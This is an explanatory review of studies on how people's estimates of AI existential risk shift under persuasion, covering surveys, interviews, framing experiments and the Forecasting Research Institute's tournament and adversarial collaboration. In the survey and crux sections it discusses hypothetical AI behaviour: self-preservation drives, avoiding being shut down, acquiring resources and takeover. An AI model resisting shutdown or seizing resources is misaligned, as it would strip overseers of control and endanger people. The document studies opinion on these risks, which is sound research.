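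How far people's views moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Heard about AI risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

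None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate of the risk. Only two lowered theirs, which is no real evidence that the event made experts less worried, though Kestin and Soares speculate that experts were better able to engage with Kestin's objections. Newcomers and people already familiar with the topic gave similar estimates before the talk, but the newcomers' estimates were higher afterwards.

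People also left feeling surer of their answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a "firm, unchangeable view"), and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 points. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. But an hour with a fluent speaker can make a subject feel clearer whether or not the speaker is right. The newcomers' added confidence also doesn't show that they held firm views, since they had just changed their minds more than anyone else there, and an equally good skeptic might have changed them back.

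The study had no control group, so nobody can say how the same audience would have answered after hearing a skeptic. Kestin and Soares calculate that a split of 29 to 6 is 3,734 times more probable under the best-fitting explanation than if people had been equally likely to raise or lower their number. That rules out random drift but not politeness. Both of them had been on stage, and one had written the book, and they acknowledge that people who had just heard a speaker argue for doom might have felt pressure to report a higher number.

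The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if unimpressed people were more likely to skip the second, the results exaggerate the effect. People answered the question about prior knowledge only at the end, when those Soares had impressed might have been more willing to admit they had known little.

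### Researchers as an audience

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a more knowledgeable group. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage, and rated the statements again.

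Their answers formed two clusters. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated tended to think future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that we could always turn them off. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", which is close to the distinction Karnofsky drew in 2012. The outlooks overlap, though. Before the reading, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

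The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with that idea, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

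Field's data do not settle whether, as he suggests, skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about AI safety. And some respondents may have known the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge even though most did not recognize the term "instrumental convergence". At Harvard, familiarity was unrelated to people's estimates before the talk and was associated with lower estimates after it.

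Field found no clear evidence that reading a warning about AI makes people more concerned. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and responses to the four texts were similar. One reader complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle to concern, reading one should have had a clearer effect.

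Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust. It could also mean the survey was too small to detect a modest effect. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, and each person spent less than five minutes reading.

Conversation may move people more. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that opinion was split on both arguments. Some researchers replied that engineers would solve alignment in the normal course of development or catch problems in testing. Others said that people are not perfectly aligned with one another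 either, or that nobody would give a machine an objective that led to such behavior. Many assumed that someone else, such as the government or the leading companies, was dealing with the problem.

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These answers predate ChatGPT's release, so it cannot explain them.

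In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates tried to work out which researchers had been open to changing their minds. Neither a researcher's opinion of the two arguments nor their guess about when human-level AI would arrive predicted a lasting effect. People new to the subject may have been more affected, but the data were too messy to be sure. The best predictor was whether they had said during the interview that they had changed their minds. Researchers who thought human-level AI would never arrive hardly ever said they had. Such arguments had not moved Bengio either while he thought human-level AI was far off. But the researchers who said "never" were not all firm in that view, since nine of the 30 who said it at some point also estimated when human-level AI might arrive.

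The interviews probably make persuasion look easier than it is. Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have done so, and it is awkward to tell an interviewer that an hour of conversation had no effect. A "lasting effect" could also be small or in either direction. A researcher who found Gates's arguments weaker than expected, and became a firmer skeptic, could truthfully have reported one.

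### Fear, and what it crowds out

People can be persuaded to worry more without being given better reasons. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

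The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most and the hopeful one least. After reading the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, the hopeful one by slightly more, though that difference may be due to chance.

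Roniger's study is better evidence than the Harvard survey that the material itself changed people's answers, because she used a control group. It can't show whose views changed, because nobody gave an estimate beforehand, and Roniger has recommended a study that asks questions before and after. She also says she tested too many things at once. A commenter noted that the study used only one article for each mood, so something besides the mood might explain the differences.

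In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about AI risks. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, every story raised concern, and stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones. An identifiable victim does not make harm from AI any more likely, so at least some of what moves people in these studies is not evidence about the size of the risk. A touching story about a patient cured by AI would presumably also move people without being evidence about the size of the risk.

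Critics such as the editors of *Nature* object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some saw five headlines about existential threats, others saw headlines about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

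The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale in one of the same experiments, the effect was not clearly distinguishable from chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the second experiment, people who had seen these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, roughly as the critics would expect, but the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this. Participants in every group remained more concerned about AI's ability to cause immediate harms, and about the likelihood of such harms, than about existential risks.

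This is good evidence that alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. But the critics also worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out in a review of the research that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A government office with ten staff has to choose which harms to work on, whereas someone filling in a survey can rate them all as serious.

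People may also accept that a danger exists without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at which messages about AI would prompt people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. The method only ranks the themes against each other, so extinction may still motivate people, though less than unemployment does. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and policy, and they were studying how to mobilize the public rather than what people believe.

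### How far people move, and for how long

On some subjects, people with strong opinions change their views a lot in one sitting. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as one about the moon landing or the September 11 attacks. Each explained their reasons and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Most then either talked to an AI model that argued against the theory or read a single message from it.

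In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, which used a newer model, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. In that second experiment, 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale finished on the "false" side.

Costello and colleagues then changed one feature at a time to see which ones mattered. They found no detectable difference when they warned people that the AI would try to persuade them, called the exchange a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced the drop in belief to 3.8 points. People who had heard many counterarguments before changed their beliefs about as much as those who had not, but people who thought the earlier counterarguments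 had been weak changed theirs somewhat less.

Hearing the other side in general is different from hearing a good answer to one's own reasons. In AI Impacts' poll and Field's survey, people read a text chosen by someone who didn't know what they believed or why, whereas the AI replied to each person's own reasons. A similar conversation about AI risk might move people more than a standard text does, in either direction.

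Arguments about AI risk might move people less than the conspiracy dialogues did. The AI could tell a moon landing skeptic that a horizontal rod held out the flag, and specific facts of that kind made up almost half of its claims in the first experiment. Nobody can look up whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers. This may matter less than it seems, because facts also helped persuade voters, whose choices aren't matters of settled fact either. Costello and colleagues cite research from the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where AI canvassers became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts.

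Likelihood ratios make these effects easier to compare. Someone who moved by the average amount in each study would have treated one of AI Impacts' arguments as evidence with a ratio of about 1.07, and the evening at Harvard as evidence with a ratio of about 1.3. The conversations about conspiracies would count as evidence against the theory with a ratio of between 1.8 and 2.1. At 1.07, it would take about ten new arguments to double someone's odds of doom. Most people in AI Impacts' poll and at the Harvard talk gave the same answer twice, which the averages don't show.

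Little is known about how long such changes last. AI Impacts, Field, and Kestin and Soares all collected their second answers in the same sitting as the first. Gates followed up after half a year, but asked only whether the interview had affected people. In a 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs, the effect of a single conversation with an AI had hardly changed after two months. It is much less certain that changes in views on AI risk would last, because people who hear one side's case will soon come across the other's. The newcomers at Harvard went up by 12 points in an hour, and a few lines of counterargument moved most people down in AI Impacts' first poll. However, forecasters who spent months on each other's arguments in 2022 mostly kept their original views.

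## Why did experts and forecasters who studied each other's arguments not converge?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 people who disagreed about existential risk the chance to persuade one another. About half were experts and half were superforecasters. The experts included AI researchers, people who studied nuclear, biological or climate risks, and generalists who worked on existential risk at think tanks.

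Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but prizes for forecasts about 2100 cannot wait until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this makes ordinary tournaments poorly suited to the subject, so the organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate predictions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined teams that mixed the two, and finally saw another team's reasoning.

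In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither AI experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

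The two groups often agreed about the near future, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it only five years later, in 2035 (AI systems reached that standard in 2025).

Readers of the results suspected that the participants had hardly engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough for even a smart person to absorb the case for AI risk. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he was unprepared to argue his own side because he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype.

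### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The institute tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people try to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

Eleven skeptics took part, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

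The skeptics began by reading Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world within decades. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarize the other's views. Most of the remaining discussion was on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when it became combative.

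The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world economic output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

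Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but it isn't clear that the skeptics persuaded them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had moved because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One of those three went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. A fourth had shifted some probability to an AI takeover that would not count as a catastrophe under the definition. A fifth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason.

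Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typo. Their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would produce that rise in the median. The evening at Harvard with Soares had an average effect equivalent to a ratio of about 1.3.

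Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of convergence: poor engagement, different expectations about the next few years, different expectations about the long run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

### Each side could state the other's case

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The skeptics' list included how hard it would be to kill everyone, how many things would have to go wrong, and the lack of real examples behind the theory. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the skeptics. The skeptics knew that the concerned participants worried about the difficulty of alignment, developers' incentives to be careless, and instrumental convergence. One skeptic, alias Blake, stated the concerned case with feeling and included a complaint about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

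The one difference between the lists was that skeptics were much more likely to give precaution as a good reason for concern, on the grounds that even an unlikely danger deserves attention if it is large enough. Concerned participants rarely mentioned this, presumably because they did not think the danger was unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, and elsewhere "strong" evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because people can recite an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

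The skeptics also spent more time on the project, a median of 80 hours compared with 31 for the concerned participants, and the extra reading and sessions with specialists went to the skeptics. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of whether skeptical arguments persuade concerned people.

Recruitment is a bigger problem. Open Philanthropy funded the study. Its staff recommended many of the concerned participants, and others came through the wider effective altruism network, so this group was not a sample of AI experts in general. The skeptics had already kept their low estimates through four months of persuasion in 2022, so they were likely to keep them through another two. Still, they could have raised their estimates to 2% or 3% if they had found flaws in their earlier thinking, and the highest final estimate among them was 2%.

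Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also tend to end without a clear winner. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some of that last group objected to the question because they thought the evidence mattered, not their opinions. At least fifteen of the 22 people in the AI project revised their estimates, but most of the revisions were small, and several had nothing to do with the other side's arguments.

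### How to score a crux

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, their views would soon converge as events unfolded. To test this, participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. Participants then made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising and spent longer on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers used these figures to calculate how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

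Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If the event happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average back to the starting point:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The possible changes in a person's estimate have to average out to zero, because anyone who expects to end up at 20% on average already has a reason to say 20% today. A good crux is therefore a question whose answer they expect to move their estimate a long way, in a direction they don't yet know. Here a one-in-five chance of falling 18.8 points balances a four-in-five chance of rising 4.7 points.

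The score, which Rosenberg and colleagues call the value of information, is the amount of uncertainty a person expects the answer to remove. For a probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, it is 0.2442 at 25%, 0.1009 at 6.2% and 0.2642 at 29.7%. The person in the example can therefore expect their uncertainty after learning the answer to be 0.2 × 0.1009 + 0.8 × 0.2642, or about 0.2315. The crux removes 0.0127, about 5% of the original uncertainty. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it.

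That example is roughly what the median concerned participant got from the question on the list that was most informative for them. The median skeptic's best question was worth nearly 10% as much as knowing the outcome, but skeptics had much less uncertainty to remove. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising above 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1% accounts for the full 0.1%. So anyone who starts that low and reasons consistently will expect to stay low, even if they are open-minded.

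The two groups also differed on which developments would change their minds. Concerned participants cared more about alignment. If experts agreed by 2030 that a solution had been found that should work in principle, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 2%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics cared more about new technologies that could kill everyone and AI systems that sought power in the real world. For both groups, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Six questions were uninformative to the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

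Much faster economic growth mattered more, but not in a way that would bring participants' views closer together. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave a 2% chance. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI useful enough to produce that growth would have to be under control, while others thought it would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous.

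### The best shared crux

One question that stood out as likely to bring the two sides closer was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, whose disagreement this question would reduce by a typical amount.

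| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake started 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a no would narrow it to about 19. If the chance of a yes is 22%, a compromise between their two forecasts, the average gap after the answer is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement, learning the answer would close 5.35% of the gap on average.

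Even that one-point narrowing depends on using the compromise forecast of the tests. Under Yael's own forecast, the gap should not shrink, because Yael expects to end up at 22.9% on average. Under Blake's forecast, a no is more likely, and the average gap falls to about 20.9 points. So only Blake has reason to expect Yael to move slightly toward Blake's view.

The same would happen in the groups as a whole. A yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but that skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and a no would lower their estimate only to about 23%. If this question does bring the two sides closer, it will probably be because years pass without the dangerous abilities appearing and concerned people become slightly less worried.

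The exact figures don't deserve much weight. The sample was too small for Rosenberg and colleagues to rank most of the questions reliably, and people find it hard to say how they would react to events that haven't happened. One question was about two hypothetical disasters by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential risk after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% was lower than their estimate without any disasters. In the longer exercise, one of them said 90% and another said 6%.

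Participants also failed to predict how their own views would change during the project. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because governments had begun to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues also never asked how learning several answers together would affect participants. Several surprising answers that all favored the same side could close far more than 5% of the gap.

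### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median skeptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, the median skeptic said 2450, and three skeptics said never.

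Skeptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. They thought some important tasks would still need people, as driving does despite years of work on self-driving cars. They also thought that an AI would need robots to gain power over the physical world, and that robots would lag behind software. People might also build powerful AI but choose not to use it widely, because it cost too much or because they had agreed not to. The median skeptic put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 20.4%, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Unlike Bengio, who had stayed calm before 2023 because he thought human-level AI was far off, these skeptics thought it would probably arrive this century but that the danger was still far off.

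At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked how likely AI or its misuse was to cause at least one of a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median estimate was 40% among concerned participants and 30% among skeptics.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
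|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns do not add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

On these figures, the skeptics did not think AI was harmless. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. But the two groups agreed less than their medians suggest. At least three quarters of the concerned participants were more pessimistic about the next thousand years than the median skeptic. The skeptics' 30% also includes futures in which humanity survives but people are miserable. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000, and most of the evidence that superforecasters are accurate comes from political questions that were settled within two years.

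A broader definition of catastrophe also makes the two groups look closer in ratio but further apart in percentage points. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 points above the skeptics' and more than 160 times as high. For the wider set of outcomes before 2100, it was 27 points above the skeptics' but less than five times as high. Neither question properly covers a permanent AI takeover in which most people survive in reasonable comfort.

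A broader definition doesn't resolve the disagreement over how likely AI is to kill people, either. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave a 1% chance.

The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100. The median concerned participant put the probability at 12%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.02%. Skeptics argued that an AI could have many possible goals, few of which would require killing everyone. One thought a thinking machine might be just as happy doing pure mathematics. Blake pointed out that nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach. Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need to hate people to kill them. It might want the resources people use, see them as a threat, or kill them as a side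 effect of some huge project, much as humans have reshaped most of the planet with little regard for other mammals.

### Slow change or a more intelligent species

Rosenberg and colleagues thought that many of these arguments were about more than AI. Skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is very unlikely to end suddenly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but skeptics applied this to the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old is about to die out, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that this species will carry on safely alongside machines smarter than itself.

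They also disagreed about long arguments. Skeptics thought it unlikely that everyone would die, because many separate things would have to go wrong first. Concerned participants said that humanity's survival depends on many separate things going right. One of them, under the alias Teshi, called the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

Whether a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong or only one can matter more than any of the individual estimates. Suppose AI poses four independent problems, each with an invented 30% chance of going badly. If a catastrophe requires all four to go badly, its probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If any one is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 76%, so two people who agree on every individual estimate could still end up on opposite sides of the debate.

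Skeptics also doubted that theory helped much with this kind of forecast. One said he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". Blake said reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory has something like mathematics behind it. Concerned participants knew that plausible theories often fail, and one listed this among the skeptics' best points. But they thought history offered no good guide to something as new as advanced AI, so reasoning from theory was the best anyone could do.

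If this is right, it explains how skeptics could spend 80 hours on the case for concern, learn to state it well and hardly change their minds. A skeptic who thinks clever people can build a convincing chain of reasoning for almost anything will give the next chain a likelihood ratio close to 1. The concerned participants also heard little that could persuade them, because the skeptics kept pointing to the general difficulty of prediction and offered few specific refutations. People who want to know which step of an argument is wrong learn little from hearing that long arguments usually contain an error.

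The worldview explanation has weaker support than the others. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from what participants wrote and said, and did not measure anyone's worldview separately, so "they have different worldviews" could mean little more than that they disagree. A better test, which Rosenberg and colleagues suggest for future research, would be whether the same people split in the same way over unrelated subjects. The 2022 tournament results are weak evidence that they would. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every kind of human extinction in the tournament, including extinction by nuclear weapons and by disease, although the gap was by far the largest for AI.

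### Design or emergence

None of the four explanations was that the two sides had different moral values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked at this possibility in *Why They Disagree*, using what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. Many of the podcast's guests are scientists and technologists.

Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and sort the premises by type. They then used the models to compare the reasoning behind 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with the reasoning behind 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, and find claims that could not both be true. Most of the guests had never debated each other. The researchers counted a disagreement as a root if settling the others would not resolve it.

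| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and predictions. Others were about definitions. Guests spent much of their time discussing present facts, but disagreed about them less than that would suggest.

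One comparison is between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defenses to keep up. For instance, he expects each person's own AI assistant to block other AI systems' attempts to manipulate them, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of errors forever. Both men think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how suddenly dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

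Koçak and colleagues summarize the dispute over existential risk as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to treat AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate and correct its behavior. Six optimistic lines of argument relied on the claim that AI lacks the drives that would make it want to do harm, because it is designed rather than evolved. Pessimists tend to treat AI as a process that produces abilities and goals nobody planned. Their most common argument, which twelve speakers used, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Field found a similar split between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

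The analysis only slightly supports the idea that the two sides differ in their taste for long arguments. On this podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

The method may partly explain the shortage of moral disagreement. People often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about what is good or bad. But the method did find disputes about values when guests discussed whether an AI companion can replace human company. The choice of guests may matter more. Critics such as Paris Marx, who object to talk of extinction because of whom it benefits and whom it ignores, disagree about more than causes and predictions, and a show that mostly features scientists and technologists may have few such guests. Koçak and colleagues also cite the adversarial collaboration as independent confirmation that the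 dispute isn't moral, but its organizers weren't testing for that.

Koçak and colleagues are fairly hopeful about disputes over causes and predictions, since research can narrow disputes over causes and time will settle the predictions. The scores from the adversarial collaboration suggest this could be slow. The participants expected the best shared question they could find, which would resolve in seven years, to close about a twentieth of the gap between them.

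## Do events change minds where arguments do not?

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, so the Forecasting Research Institute could start to check whose forecasts had been better. Events like these can change what people expect AI to be able to do, how dangerous they think it is, and what they are willing to say about it in public. Each of these can change without the others. For example, a new model can astonish people without convincing them that it is dangerous, and someone who has been frightened for years can suddenly decide to say so.

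### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

The settled questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public.

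Both groups, especially the superforecasters, also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
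| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column gives each result's likelihood ratio. Each result was two to four times more probable on the experts' view of AI progress than on the superforecasters'. The four results are far from independent, because a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, could produce all of them. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the speed of AI should now lean towards the experts, but by odds closer to 4 to 1 than 65 to 1.

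The experts were not more accurate than the superforecasters overall, partly because they were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but the experts overestimated it by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but only AI progressed faster than the superforecasters expected.

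None of this settled who is right about 2100. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so the best forecasters were about as worried as the rest. That comparison used all 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, so it leaves open whether the people who did best on the AI questions were more worried about AI.

The bigger difficulty is that a test score measures what a system can do, while the two sides mostly disagree about whether people can control it. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI this century, so learning that it is coming sooner than expected gives them little reason to change their minds. It should matter much more to people who were unworried because they thought such AI was far off, as Bengio once was.

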